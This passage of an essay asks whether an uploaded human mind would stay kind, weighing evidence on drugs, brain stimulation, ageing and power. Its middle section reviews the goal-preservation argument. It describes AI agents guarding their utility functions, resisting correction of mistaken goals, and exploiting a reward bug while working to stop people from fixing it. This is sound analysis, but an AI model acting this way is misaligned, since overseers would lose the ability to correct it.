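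Volunteers on levodopa chose about ten more shocks for the stranger than volunteers on the placebo did, and they no longer put a clearly higher price on the stranger's pain than on their own. This result is weaker because levodopa did not significantly change the price of the stranger's pain taken alone, and Crockett and colleagues found no significant difference between the two drugs' effects on the gap between self and stranger (p = 0.152).

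### Asking people whether they have changed

A dose of citalopram wears off in about a day. Psychedelic drugs such as psilocybin, which comes from certain mushrooms, also act on serotonin receptors, but people often say that a single dose permanently changed what they care about. In interviews for *The phenomenology of psilocybin*, some participants reported greater empathy and less interest in possessions, and one had moved towards a vegan diet.

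Kerr-Gaffney, Myrtle and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of psilocybin on personality, psychiatric symptoms, and values*, analysed a placebo-controlled trial that tested such claims. Sixty healthy people took 10 or 25 mg of psilocybin, and 29 took a starch placebo. Twelve weeks later, participants rated how much their concern for others had changed since dosing, from −2 (strongly decreased) to +2 (strongly increased). The average rating was 0.15 after the placebo, 0.53 after 10 mg and 0.66 after 25 mg.

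The trial also measured agreeableness, empathy and sense of social responsibility before and after the drug, and found no difference between the groups. The change may have been real but too small to detect with about 30 people per group. Or people may have believed they had become more caring when they had not. Most could probably tell whether they had taken psilocybin, and many had probably heard what it is supposed to do. This second explanation seems at least as likely, and it would also apply to a transcribed person who asked for an edit to make them kinder and was then asked whether it had worked.

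Better studies have weakened other claims about psychedelics. In 2018, a small trial found that depressed patients held less authoritarian views after psilocybin, but the trial was not randomised and the patients knew what they were taking. *Effects of psychedelic use on authoritarian attitudes revisited* (Simonsson, Lyons and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same change in 269 people who took psychedelics on their own initiative, 28 healthy volunteers and 59 depressed patients, and found no significant change in any group. Only the study of the depressed patients was randomised. Their average score on a five-point scale fell by 0.03 with psilocybin and 0.06 with an ordinary antidepressant. Most participants were not very authoritarian to begin with, so their scores had little room to fall.

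Something similar happened with beliefs about the nature of reality. *Psychedelics alter metaphysical beliefs* reported a shift away from the view that everything is physical, but a later study that followed people over time found little or no change, according to the commentary *On the need for metaphysics in psychedelic therapy and research*.

Very few researchers have looked at how people behave after taking psychedelics. *The effect of psilocybin on empathy and prosocial behavior*, a review, calls the findings mixed. It notes that offenders with a history of psychedelic use were more likely to obey the rules of community supervision, but those offenders may have differed from the others in many ways before taking the drugs. In one trial listed in *Catalyst for change*, psilocybin increased emotional empathy but did not affect moral decisions.

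### Electrodes

In deep brain stimulation, surgeons implant electrodes deep in the brain and connect them to a battery, usually in the chest. Doctors can then adjust the current from outside the body or switch it off, so the treatment is more like a setting than any drug is.

In a Dutch case from 2004, brain stimulation allowed a 62-year-old man with severe Parkinson's disease to move again, but it made him manic and he ran up large debts. Without it, he was sane but bedridden. His doctors switched the stimulation off, judged him competent to decide, and asked what he wanted. He chose to have the stimulation and live in a psychiatric hospital.

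Side effects can also be harmless and very specific. In 2014, another Dutch team described a man with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) who came to love Johnny Cash's songs some months after his stimulation began. Whenever the battery ran down, he went back to the music he had liked before. The surgeons had targeted part of the brain's reward system to relieve his anxiety and had no reason to expect a change in his taste in music.

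*Clarifying the Normative Significance of 'Personality Changes' Following Deep Brain Stimulation* (Pugh, 2020) mentions other patients who developed an excessive sex drive or became apathetic. Such reports show that these changes happen but not how often. In 2018 Frederic Gilbert and colleagues argued that ethicists had based a large literature about personality changes on very few cases. A 2025 review, *Current Neuroethical Perspectives on Deep Brain Stimulation and Neuromodulation for Neuropsychiatric Disorders*, gives their argument some support. Of the 77 publications it covered, 65 were reviews, commentaries and other opinion pieces, ten were interview studies and two contained quantitative data. *Does Personality Change Follow Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease Patients?* (Wilt, Merner and colleagues, 2021) also lists the lack of randomised trials as a general weakness of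 the research.

Personality changes after stimulation could still be common, even though the evidence for them is thin. In interviews published in 2006, about two-thirds of 29 Parkinson's patients told French researchers that they felt strange or unfamiliar to themselves after the operation. Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues (2018) replied to Gilbert in *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality* that even the trials he wanted might not show whether stimulation directly causes such changes. A patient who can suddenly walk again may change because their life has changed. Doctors also often reduce dopamine drugs after surgery, which may be why six of the nine stimulated patients in the Swedish questionnaire study said their compulsions had improved and none said they had become worse.

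People with OCD often describe the treatment differently. For *Becoming more oneself?*, Dutch researchers asked 18 of them whether they felt, thought or acted differently and whether they had changed as a person. Some felt they had become more themselves. *Phenomenological Changes Associated with Deep Brain Stimulation for Obsessive Compulsive Disorder* suggests this is because patients whose obsessions recede can act more in line with their own desires. It adds that a change of character may be an unwanted side effect in Parkinson's disease but part of the recovery in OCD.

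A patient's approval afterwards is therefore hard to interpret. The person with OCD wanted relief before the operation and was glad of it later, so there was no value drift by this report's definition. The Dutch man also consented while the stimulator was off, but he accepted the mania only because the stimulation let him move. His consent would have meant much less if his doctors had asked him only while he was manic.

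Nobody seems to have counted how many patients come to approve of a change they would have rejected beforehand. Researchers who run trials of newer devices, which adjust the current automatically, worry about this possibility. *Researcher Perspectives on Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Trials* reports that 30% of them raised unwanted effects on personality and identity. The hardest cases were patients who did not recognise that their mental state was harming them.

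### Making people better on purpose

In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argue that humans can now wipe out life on Earth and that traditional moral education probably can't improve people enough to prevent it. They therefore want research into moral bioenhancement, which means improving people's morals with drugs, genetic changes or other biological methods.

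Their main critic, John Harris, supports other kinds of human enhancement. He thinks that being good depends on working out what is right, so that education and clearer thinking would improve people's conduct more than altering their feelings. He also thinks that good conduct is worth something only if people are free to do wrong. His emphasis on judgement fits the evidence about citalopram. A nurse has to hurt people with needles, so one with an overwhelming aversion to causing pain would give worse care.

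Much of the argument about freedom concerns an imaginary computer called the God Machine, which predicts people's decisions and blocks the atrocious ones. Persson and Savulescu (2016), in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, reply that effective moral enhancement depends on moral reasoning and does not replace it. In a second reply, *Enharrisment*, they add that devices which take away freedom, such as the God Machine, are not moral enhancements. Both sides want people to reason about what is right, but they disagree about whether a drug could help people who do so act on their conclusions.

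Whether drugs or brain stimulation could make people more moral is largely a factual question. In *Better living through chemistry*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow objects that changing behaviour in ways we like is not enough to count as moral enhancement. If it were, alcohol, ecstasy and marijuana would also make people more moral. A stricter test would measure whether people help others more when helping takes real sacrifice and nobody is watching, in several kinds of situation, and whether they still do so months later.

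No drug or device has passed that test. Citalopram made people give up money in private to spare a stranger pain, but that result comes from one laboratory task after a single dose. Tens of millions of people take antidepressants of this kind for years, but nobody has shown that they become more generous, and many complain that the drugs dull their feelings, including affection. The changes reported after psilocybin are broad and lasting, but most are self-reported. Oxytocin's effect on trust did not replicate well. Doctors use brain stimulation to treat illness, so they have had little reason to measure kindness. Researchers have rarely looked for general benevolence, so an effect could exist that nobody has found.

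Some supporters now propose something more modest. *Moral enhancement and cheapened achievement* suggests that people could choose to take psychedelics, alongside therapy or spiritual practice, to help them see moral reasons that they would then have to weigh for themselves. This avoids much of Harris's objection, but if someone became kinder, it would be hard to tell how much the drug had contributed.

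Engineers working on the transcribed nurse could search much faster than drug researchers can, by trying thousands of edits on copies of her and keeping whichever edit made a copy give most generously in tests. But an edit that gave her her colleague's wish to look good might score as well as one that made her warmer, unless the copies believed nobody was watching.

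## Would a mind that can edit itself protect its values?

If the engineers gave the transcribed nurse access to her own files, she could edit them too, and whether she stayed kind would depend partly on which changes she wanted. Some writers on AI think self-modification is safer than it sounds, because someone who cares about other people has a reason to keep caring about them.

### Gandhi and the pill

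In the usual illustration, someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses because he foresees that people would die if he took it, and he doesn't want anyone to die. He might enjoy the killing afterwards, but that doesn't persuade him, because he is still a pacifist when he decides.

This is the goal-preservation argument, and it does not depend on Gandhi being a saint. An agent, meaning anything that chooses actions to reach its goals, predicts what it would do after an edit and judges that by its current values. If the edit would remove one of those values, the edited agent would do less to promote it, so the agent refuses. An egoist would turn down a pill for selflessness for the same reason.

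In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) applied the argument to machines. He predicted that nearly all advanced AI systems would guard their utility functions against change unless designed not to. A utility function scores every possible outcome by how desirable it is. In *AGI-08 Talk*, a transcript of his presentation of the paper, Omohundro (2009) gives the example of a machine that loves books. If a fault or an arsonist gave it the goal of burning them, it would work against everything it had wanted before.

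He allowed a few exceptions. A machine might delete part of its utility function if that part took up a lot of memory and the machine never expected to use it. It might also adopt a desire for revenge and show this to its enemies to deter attacks. A transcribed person could have a similar reason to change. If criminals threatened to delete the nurse's friends unless she paid, she might edit herself so that she could never give in to a threat, and show the criminals that she had. This would serve her present values if it deterred threats, but if somebody threatened her friends anyway, she would let them die.

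### Three ways to judge an edit

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned the argument into a theorem and showed that it fails for some kinds of agent. In their model, an agent scores each step of the future from 0 to 1 and counts later steps for less. If each year counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, the value of a plan is

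u₁ + 0.9u₂ + 0.81u₃ + …

where u₁ is the score for the first year, u₂ the score for the second, and so on. If every year has the same score, the total is ten times that score.

Suppose the nurse's work for poor children scores 0.6 a year, so her present life is worth 6. An edit would make her perfectly content with whatever happens, and she would then stop working for the children. Each year would score only 0.1 by her present standards but 1 by her new ones. Her decision depends on whether she predicts the choices of her present or her edited self, and on which self's standards she uses.

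| Kind of agent | Expects future choices to come from | Scores the future by | Value without the edit | Value with the edit | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | The edited self | Present standards | 6 | 1 | Refuses |
| Ignorant | The present self | Present standards | 6 | 6 | Doesn't mind either way |
| Hedonistic | Either | The edited self's standards | 6 | 10 | Accepts |

The numbers are invented, but the three kinds of agent come from Everitt and colleagues. They proved that if a realistic agent starts out choosing as well as possible, every version it turns itself into will also choose as well as possible by the original standards. Such an agent can still make harmless edits, such as speeding up its calculations. An ignorant agent may damage itself because it doesn't realise that an edit will affect its later decisions.

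The proof rests on strong assumptions. The agent must know which of its actions would change it and how, have a definite utility function, and always pick the option with the highest expected utility. The theorem covers only edits the agent makes to itself, so other people could still change the agent. The theorem also doesn't rule out an agent that leaves its goals alone but tampers with the information it receives.

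If its designers had given it the wrong goals, an agent this stable would resist correction, and it might edit itself to stop learning. A nurse who cared only about people and protected her values this strictly would take precautions against ever caring about animals.

### A person is a different kind of agent

The nurse discovers much of what she cares about when a case comes up, such as a doctor lying to a dying patient, because she has no utility function to look up. Omohundro thought that a machine with goals buried in its code would want to write them out clearly before it modified itself. She could try to do the same, but if she then edited herself to follow the list, any values she had left out would be unprotected.

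She also couldn't foresee what most edits would do. Doctors took years to recognise some effects of the dopamine drugs, and those drugs are simple compared with changing thousands of connections. Trying an edit on a copy first would help, if the copy ran long enough for such effects to show.

The nurse's desires conflict, so her present values may not give a single answer. Omohundro describes someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and who could waste a lifetime driving in circles. When the nurse reads the charity's letters, she would like to be more generous, but after a week of night shifts she would like to care less. Whether an edit looks good to her might depend on when she considers it.

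A self-editor can also be tempted. Someone who means to stop playing a computer game at midnight may decide at midnight to play for ten more minutes, and keep making the same decision until dawn. Character changes slowly, so living people who would like to care less usually have time to change their minds, but a self-editor with no restrictions could make the change in a minute.

These failings matter much less when an edit's effect is obvious and horrifies the person considering it. Nobody needs a complete list of their values to refuse a pill that would make them a murderer. So the argument gives good grounds to expect that a benevolent transcribed person would refuse large, predictable changes for the worse. It gives much weaker grounds to expect her to refuse an edit that she wants for some other reason and that would affect her kindness in a way she has not thought of.

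Living people don't always protect their values, even when they see a change coming. The philosopher Nick Bostrom points out that someone who doesn't particularly like children may decide to have one, knowing that they will come to love the child for its own sake. In an online discussion of self-improvement, one person said that people's goals change all the time and that people are usually pleased about it, because they judge the change by their new goals. Another replied that someone who deleted their own intelligence wouldn't regret that either.

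### Which self decides

Even a perfectly informed nurse might not know what it means to judge an edit by her present values. In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished between what people want and what they want to want. He described an addict who hates his craving for a drug and wishes it did not control him. Another addict has the same craving and is happy with it. A third has no view about which of his desires he should act on and just follows the strongest. Frankfurt called such a creature a wanton and thought it was not a person in the full sense.

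If all three could edit themselves, the unhappy addict would delete his craving, if he could bring himself to do it before his next dose. Self-modification might then make him more faithful to his values than he had been before. The contented addict would leave his craving alone or protect it. The wanton might make any change at all, depending on what he craved at the time.

Frankfurt's idea gives a plausible answer in the nurse's case. After a bad week she wants to stop pitying her patients, but she also wants to be someone who is moved by pity, and the second desire seems to represent her better. Other philosophers have asked why it should have this authority, since it is only another desire. The objection is stronger for an emulation, because both desires are stored in the same files. Someone could edit the nurse to enjoy cruelty and then to approve of enjoying it, and she would have no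 inner conflict.

The desire that a person endorses may also be the worse one. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery, but he has grown up believing that this is stealing from Jim's owner. He feels ashamed of the sympathy that stops him turning Jim in. In 1974, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett used Huck as an example of a good feeling in conflict with a bad morality. If Huck could have edited his own mind, he might have deleted his sympathy and been proud of doing so.

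Good people revise their standards too. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, describes growing up as partly choosing between moralities. A child chooses by simple rules of thumb at first, and later by more complex ones, such as whether a view is consistent or biased. He imagined an ideal AI that could discover that its makers had misunderstood goodness and redesign itself accordingly. The agent in the theorem would do almost the opposite and keep its makers' mistake. A transcribed person with power should probably be somewhere between the two, but nobody has worked out exactly where. She would need to protect her values enough to stop them from drifting, while still being able to correct whatever was wrong with them when engineers scanned her brain.

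### Why brains are hard to improve

Yudkowsky warned in 1999 that human minds could not tolerate changes to their architecture. He gave his reasons ten years later in an essay on the dangers of making people smarter. He argued that each part of the brain evolved alongside the others and works properly only if they keep behaving much as they do now, so improving one part takes the rest outside the conditions they evolved for. The first change might work, but the fifth or sixth would start from a brain already some way from normal.

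Yudkowsky's main example is Williams syndrome, which results from the loss of a small piece of chromosome 7. People with the syndrome are unusually sociable, and as children they often show no fear of strangers. They tend to be much better at speaking than at arithmetic or working with shapes. The anthropologist Terrence Deacon suggested that the back of their cortex is smaller than usual while the frontal lobes are normal, so signals from the front have too much influence. Yudkowsky inferred that enlarging a healthy person's frontal lobes might cause a similar imbalance.

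That inference is fairly speculative. Researchers have since linked the sociability to particular missing genes, so relative size may not be the explanation. But the syndrome does show that a small change can affect both how someone feels about other people and how they solve puzzles. A mind that can edit itself would need to worry about that.

His other example is psychosis. Lack of sleep or certain drugs can trigger it, and in most cases nobody can identify a large fault in the brain. He warned that some kinds of madness might develop too slowly to show up when a person tested an edit, and that someone whose goals shifted slightly with each change might never notice.

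On the other hand, brains can often withstand considerable damage before a person's moral character changes. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay added that bodies are modular enough for surgeons to transplant kidneys, even though we didn't evolve to receive transplants. But natural selection could favor brains that tolerated damage because injuries happened throughout our evolution, while a frontal lobe twice the normal size never occurred.

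Bostrom and Anders Sandberg suggest judging how risky a change is by asking why evolution hasn't already made it, if it is such a good idea. Sometimes there is a harmless answer. A larger brain needs more food and makes birth more dangerous, but neither matters to an emulation. Evolution also favoured people who left many descendants, whether or not they helped strangers, so people's limited kindness to strangers is no evidence that extra kindness would damage the nurse. If nobody can think of a harmless answer, the change probably has a hidden drawback.

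### Becoming cleverer and staying the same

In a LessWrong debate about whether emulation would make AI safer, one participant claimed that nobody could raise an emulation's intelligence in steps and keep its values fixed, because nobody can hold something constant without understanding it. Each improved mind would want slightly different things from the last one and would have no reason to go back, so the errors would never correct themselves. A reader of *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, a survey of ways to make people smarter, similarly objected that increasing intelligence without changing preferences is the central problem in making AI safe, and saw no reason why a human mind would avoid it.

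Emulations may be a worse starting point than living people. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* notes that most methods start with a normal brain, but engineers would have filled in many details of an emulation with whatever seemed to work.

The opponent in the LessWrong debate replied that human preferences have changed over the centuries and that hardly anyone thinks this was a disaster. A large and varied group of enhanced people might also correct the few who went badly wrong. The opponent agreed that any drift from a person's true preferences would be bad, but thought a little could be worth accepting if the alternative was an even more dangerous AI.

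Both of them treated intelligence as one thing, but some parts of it look much easier to separate from values than others. An emulation who wanted to multiply large numbers could pass them to an ordinary computer chip instead of simulating the neurons involved. Engineers would have to detect when she was trying to multiply and feed the answer back into her brain. This would be difficult, but it is hard to see how it would affect her pity, since living people have used calculators for decades without any obvious loss of kindness.

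Speed is another likely candidate for editing. If every part of the brain runs ten times faster, each part still gets the same signals in the same order. But the ordinary world would cause a problem, because brains learn to connect events that happen close together, and its events would seem far apart to a fast brain. A simulated world running at the same speed as the brain would avoid this.

Working memory, the small amount of information that a person can keep in mind at once, is harder to judge. Most adults can hold about four items. Suppose the nurse could hold twenty. She could compare a dozen charities in her head and might move her money to a better one, which would change how she acts on her values but not the values themselves. She might also notice that she gives more when a child in a photograph looks like her niece, and decide to stop letting that influence her. She would probably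 have approved of that change beforehand if someone had shown her the pattern. So some changes in her behavior would be signs that the edit was working. But she could also use the extra memory to build better excuses, which might be hard to tell from good reasons.

Adding memory could also be physically difficult to do in isolation. The frontal lobes help people hold things in mind, weigh choices and control themselves, so an engineer could not assume that extra memory would leave the other abilities unchanged. The case of EVR is mildly encouraging, because he lost his good judgment after surgery but kept his IQ, so the two were at least partly separate. It does not follow that raising someone's intelligence would leave their judgment equally intact.

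### One per cent at a time

Gandhi refuses the murder pill because he can foresee that he would kill people after taking it. *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, a 2012 essay by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, describes a weaker pill that would make him only 1% less reluctant to kill, and he is offered a million dollars to take it. He could save lives with the money, and at 99% of his current pacifism he still wouldn't murder anybody. So he takes the pill, and perhaps four more. But he is then slightly less pacifist, and by his new standards, becoming another 5% more murderous is also acceptable. The same thing happens after each round of pills, until Gandhi is killing people.

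Suppose each of 100 edits keeps 99% of the nurse's commitment to strangers. Half of it would be gone after 69 edits, and about 37% would remain after all 100 (0.99^100). If her warmth in the earlier model of helping also fell to 37% of its original level, her chance of helping would drop from 80% to 47% at a cost of 1, and from 35% to 11% at a cost of 3.

The sum is right if every edit weakens the commitment. If each edit were equally likely to strengthen or weaken it by 1%, most of the changes would cancel out, and after 100 edits her commitment would typically be about 10% stronger or weaker than at the start. A steady loss is more likely if the edits have a common purpose, such as making her faster at her work or less upset by it.

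The calculation also assumes that nobody compares her with the original. If she checks each edit only against the version before it, and rejects any that loses more than 5%, all 100 will pass. If she instead applies the same limit to the total loss, measured against a stored record of the original, she accepts five edits, which leave 95.1%. She refuses a sixth, which would leave 94.1%, so her total loss stays below 5% however many edits are proposed.

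In practice, a strict limit is of little use unless she can measure the loss well enough to tell when she has crossed it. In the model, when helping has a cost of 1, a 5% fall in warmth reduces how often she helps from 80% to 78%. Detecting that difference reliably would take several thousand choices by each version of her.

She would also have to keep wanting the limit. After five pills, Gandhi would like to move it to ten. Alexander suggests that, before taking any, Gandhi could swear an oath, or give his most valued possessions to a friend who will destroy them if he takes a sixth pill. Parfit's young Russian made his wife promise for much the same reason.

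A wiser Gandhi might work out without the friend's help that the man he becomes will reason as he does, so agreeing to one pill may mean agreeing to all of them. Everitt and colleagues would call the Gandhi who keeps taking pills an ignorant agent, because he assumes that his present self will make the later decisions. A realistic Gandhi would take the first pill only if he had some way to stop at the fifth.

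### Pleasure on demand

A mind with access to its own files could also make itself feel wonderful whenever it liked. Omohundro compares this to experiments in which rats with electrodes in their brains pressed a lever for pleasure and ignored food and sex. He thinks whether a machine would do this depends on what its goal refers to. A chess robot whose goal is a high number in its win counter can change the number, but doing so wouldn't help a robot whose goal is to win games of chess.

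Everitt and colleagues describe a chess program that finds a bug that lets it give itself the highest possible score forever. A hedonistic agent would use the bug and might then care only about stopping people from fixing it. A realistic agent would leave the bug alone because it would play worse chess after using it.

On this account, the nurse's values should be fairly safe. She wants actual children to live, and feeling blissful would not save any. But she also wants to feel good, as everyone does, and people do not always act on the desires they endorse.

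In 1986 Russell Portenoy and colleagues described a woman with chronic pain who had an electrode in her thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. She controlled the current with a dial, and it also gave her sexual pleasure. She came to use it all day, neglected her family, stopped washing, and developed a sore on the finger that turned the dial. Sometimes she begged her relatives to keep the device away from her, but she soon demanded it back. She resembled Frankfurt's unhappy addict, even though she had a family to help her. One patient cannot show how common this would be. Many people with stimulators can adjust them within limits and have no such trouble, probably because the current does not give them this kind of pleasure. An emulation that could edit itself freely would have no reason to accept a setting without that pleasure.

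The woman with the dial got her pleasure whatever happened to her family, so she had less reason to look after them. Not every edit for pleasure would have this effect. Jo Cameron is kind despite feeling almost no pain or anxiety. The philosopher David Pearce has proposed permanently raising everyone's mood in a way that would still let good news feel better than bad. A nurse edited in this way could be happier than any living person and still be dismayed, by her own standards, when a child died.

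### Guilt, grief and boredom

A mind could have better reasons than bliss to edit itself. *Gandhi, murder pills, and mental illness* (erratio, 2010) compares Gandhi with Charlie, a depressed man who might refuse a cure because he does not want to be deluded about how bad life is. The goal-preservation argument applies to both, so protecting their goals can also keep people from changes that would do them good. One reader replied that Charlie might accept the cure if he had competing values, such as concern for his family, who suffer from his depression.

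The nurse might have a strong case for removing some guilt. Suppose she once gave a patient the wrong dose and he died. She reported it and has double-checked every dose since, but she still wakes at night thinking about him. Deleting that one feeling would probably hurt nobody, but deleting her ability to feel guilty would be much riskier, because expecting to feel terrible about stealing time from strangers gives a person a reason not to do it, even when she isn't thinking much about them. The patients injured in infancy suggest that people may also need such feelings to learn how to treat others, and the nurse would have a lot to learn in a world of emulations.

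Grief is harder to divide up. If she lived for centuries of subjective time, she might lose hundreds of friends, and it would be cruel to insist that she feel every death as she felt the first. Her wish that distant children live doesn't obviously depend on grief, since she has never met them. But grief is part of how people find out what somebody meant to them. If she dulled it each time, she might start to treat friends as replaceable without ever choosing to.

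Removing boredom might even protect her values. After two hundred years of working on malaria, a living person would probably want to do something else, whether or not the children still needed help. But boredom also helps people notice when an activity has become pointless. In Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, an uploaded man called Peer gives himself one all-consuming passion after another, and for a time he happily spends his days turning table legs on a lathe. A nurse who could not get bored might keep sending bed nets to a country that no longer had malaria, unless she checked whether they were needed.

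Her lonely brother would have the simplest reason to edit himself, which is to stop feeling lonely. He visits the old people on his street only for the company, so deleting his loneliness would remove none of his values. The reasoning that protects Gandhi therefore gives him no reason to refuse, even though he would stop visiting them after the edit.

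## How values could change without any editing: time, power and selection

The nurse could refuse every edit and lock her files, and still come to care about different things. Experience changes people, and it would also change an emulation that learned as a brain does. How much the emulation might change depends partly on how much living adults change, which psychologists have measured.

### How much living adults change

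Researchers ask the same people the same questions years apart and calculate the correlation between the two sets of answers. A correlation of 1 means that everyone has kept their place relative to the others, so whoever cared most about helping people at the start still does. A correlation of 0 means that the first answers don't help predict the second.

*Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022) followed 1,599 Dutch people for 12 years. In this kind of research, "benevolence" means concern for people one is close to, and "universalism" includes concern for people in general. The nurse's wish that distant children live is nearer to universalism.

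| Value | After 1 year (2008–2009) | After 3 years (2017–2020) | After 12 years (2008–2020) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| Universalism | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| Power | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

People's answers matched their earlier ones no better after one year than after three. This suggests that values change slowly and that most of the mismatch arises because people answer the same questions a little differently each time. If so, dividing the 12-year figure by the one-year figure gives a rough estimate of how stable the values themselves are, about 0.8 for both benevolence and universalism.

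Younger people's values changed more. The 12-year correlation for benevolence was 0.25 among millennials and 0.49 among baby boomers. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) used German surveys lasting 18 and 26 years and found that values kept changing up to age 40. On average, people came to care more about others and less about success and power, so ordinary ageing seems to change most people in a way they would welcome.

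Only a handful of studies have followed adults' values over time, according to *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, so the evidence about longer periods comes from personality research. Roberts and DelVecchio (2000), in *The rank-order consistency of personality traits from childhood to old age*, combined 152 studies. Over intervals of about seven years, the correlation between earlier and later trait scores rose from 0.54 among students to around 0.74 between the ages of 50 and 70. Seifert, Rohrer and colleagues (2022), in *The Development of the Rank-Order Stability of the Big Five*, found further evidence that stability peaks in midlife and then declines. *Personality Stability and Change* (2022), a review, reports that narrow traits are less stable than broad ones. Compassion is narrower than agreeableness, so figures for broad traits may overstate how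 stable compassion is.

The longest good comparison of personality covers 50 years. *Sixteen Going on Sixty-Six* (Damian, Spengler and colleagues, 2019) compared 1,795 Americans' answers in high school with their answers around retirement. The average correlation was 0.31 after correction for measurement error. *Personality Stability From Age 14 to Age 77 Years* (Harris, Brett and colleagues, 2016) found no significant correlation over 63 years in 174 Scots, but teachers rated the participants at 14, while the participants and their friends or relatives gave the ratings at 77. Damian and colleagues think the change of raters may explain the result. They are probably right, since a teacher and a relative can describe the same person very differently.

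Suppose people choose the nurse because she is kinder than 98% of the population. If the correlation over the next 12 years is 0.8, someone like her will typically end up kinder than about 95%. If it is 0.31, the figure is about 74%. She would probably still be a decent person, but nobody would have chosen her to hold great power. These figures compare her with other people who have also aged. Damian and colleagues found that the average person had matured by about half a standard deviation over the 50 years, so she could fall in the ranking without becoming less kind.

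### Longer than a lifetime

No one has lived for two hundred years, so a forecast of how an emulation would change over that time depends on whether changes are assumed to keep accumulating. Replicability-Index's *Personality Over Time* (2021), a blog post about early research, estimates a correlation of 0.96 between people's personalities one year apart. If people keep changing at that rate, almost nothing of their original position relative to others will remain after a century. But part of each person's character might be permanent, while the rest fluctuates around it. Replicability-Index's *Open SOEP* (2019) cites a model in which about 70% of the measurable differences between people are lasting. The table compares the two assumptions, using a correlation of 0.96 after one year for both.

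| Years | Change accumulates steadily | 70% is permanent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| 50 | 0.13 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.70 |
| 1,000 | 0.00 | 0.70 |

The 50-year result of 0.31 lies between the two columns, but it isn't a fair test of either because the participants were first measured in adolescence, when people change quickly. Still, several decades-long studies have found correlations of about 0.2 or more, which suggests that some of a person's character is hard to lose.

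This is less certain for an emulation. Damian and colleagues suggest that people stay the same partly because their genes do, and partly because they seek out similar roles and surroundings. An emulation might not include gene activity, and it could lose its job, home and marriage the day it started running. An emulated nurse who kept nursing, among people who expected her to be kind, would still have some of the influences that had helped her stay the same.

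A person copied into a computer would probably underestimate the risk that their values would change over time. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013), in *The End of History Illusion*, questioned more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 about their personalities, values and preferences. Some reported how much they had changed in the past ten years, and others predicted how much they would change in the next ten. At every age, people remembered a good deal of change over the previous decade but expected much less over the next one.

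Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, objected that the finding relies on people's memories of their past selves, which may exaggerate how much they have changed. Quoidbach and colleagues had partly dealt with this by showing that the personality changes people remembered were about as large as those other researchers had measured in a separate group of 3,808 adults. They also found the illusion when they asked about things that are easier to remember, such as a person's best friend or favourite music. *Cultural Asymmetry Between Perceptions of Past and Future Personal Change* reports that the gap between remembered and predicted change varies in size between cultures. Even so, the nurse might sincerely promise before her scan that she would always care about the children and still be a poor judge of whether she would.

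### A thousand years in one

The economist Robin Hanson, whose book *The Age of Em* describes a society of emulations, or "ems", thinks most of them would run about a thousand times faster than a human brain. At that speed, a subjective year takes under nine hours. The nurse could go through ten years of ordinary change between Monday and Friday. If a committee reviewed her conduct once a month, she would live through about 83 years between reviews.

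Her living friends would seem extraordinarily slow.

| What happens outside | How long it lasts for her |
|---|---|
| A friend says one word | Nearly 7 minutes |
| A friend thinks for a minute before answering | 17 hours |
| A friend talks for an hour | 6 weeks |
| A friend replies to a message after a night's sleep | 11 months |
| A week passes between lunches | 19 years |

She could slow down whenever she wanted to talk to living people, but for each hour she spent at their speed, six weeks would pass for her fast colleagues. She would have to keep choosing between the two groups, and if she did any serious work at full speed, nearly all of her company would be other emulations. People tend to pick up the standards of those they live among, so after a few subjective centuries she might think about living people much as her colleagues did, for better or worse.

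People can keep caring about others who are far away. Emigrants in the nineteenth century waited months for letters and still sent money home. The nurse had never spoken to the children she was helping, so her kind of benevolence might suffer less than ambition or friendship. But she would still want to know whether the bed nets were working, and the charity's annual report would reach her once every thousand years of her experience. Living people have no experience of caring about anything on that timescale.

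On The Jim Rutt Show, Hanson estimated that a typical emulation would live through a subjective century in about a month and then need to retire. He thinks minds become less flexible as they gain experience. If so, a very old emulation might be bad at learning new work and slow to acquire new values, including better ones. Retired emulations could run more slowly to save money. At the slowest speeds, according to AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, "immortality looks a lot like dying", because almost no subjective time would pass before the world around them had disappeared.

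### Does power corrupt?

An emulation could also become far more powerful than any living person. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* points out that a single uploaded person could be copied into a vast population of fast thinkers. Living people might then depend on that person's generosity to survive.

Many psychologists have tested whether power makes people more selfish, but some of the best-known results have not held up. In 2006 Adam Galinsky and colleagues asked students to write about a time when they had power over someone, or when someone had power over them. Each student then drew a capital E on their forehead. Of those who wrote about having power, 33% drew it so that it looked right to themselves but backwards to anyone else, compared with 12% of the others. The researchers took this as a sign that power makes people worse at seeing things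 from another person's point of view. A later project repeated the experiment with about 3,400 people, at 20 sites and online, and found essentially no effect.

In a well-known 2012 field study, Paul Piff and colleagues watched 274 cars at a Californian junction and reported that drivers of expensive cars were more likely to cut in front of others. Two replication attempts published in 2023 did not find this effect, and owning an expensive car is a poor measure of power anyway.

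Experiments that give people real control over money are more convincing. In 2015 Samuel Bendahan and colleagues let leaders decide how much they and their followers earned, with some options increasing the leader's pay but reducing the group's total. Among 478 participants, leaders took these options more often when they had more followers or more freedom to choose. In a second experiment, with 240 people playing repeatedly, those who had scored higher on honesty behaved better at first, but power still made them behave worse over time.

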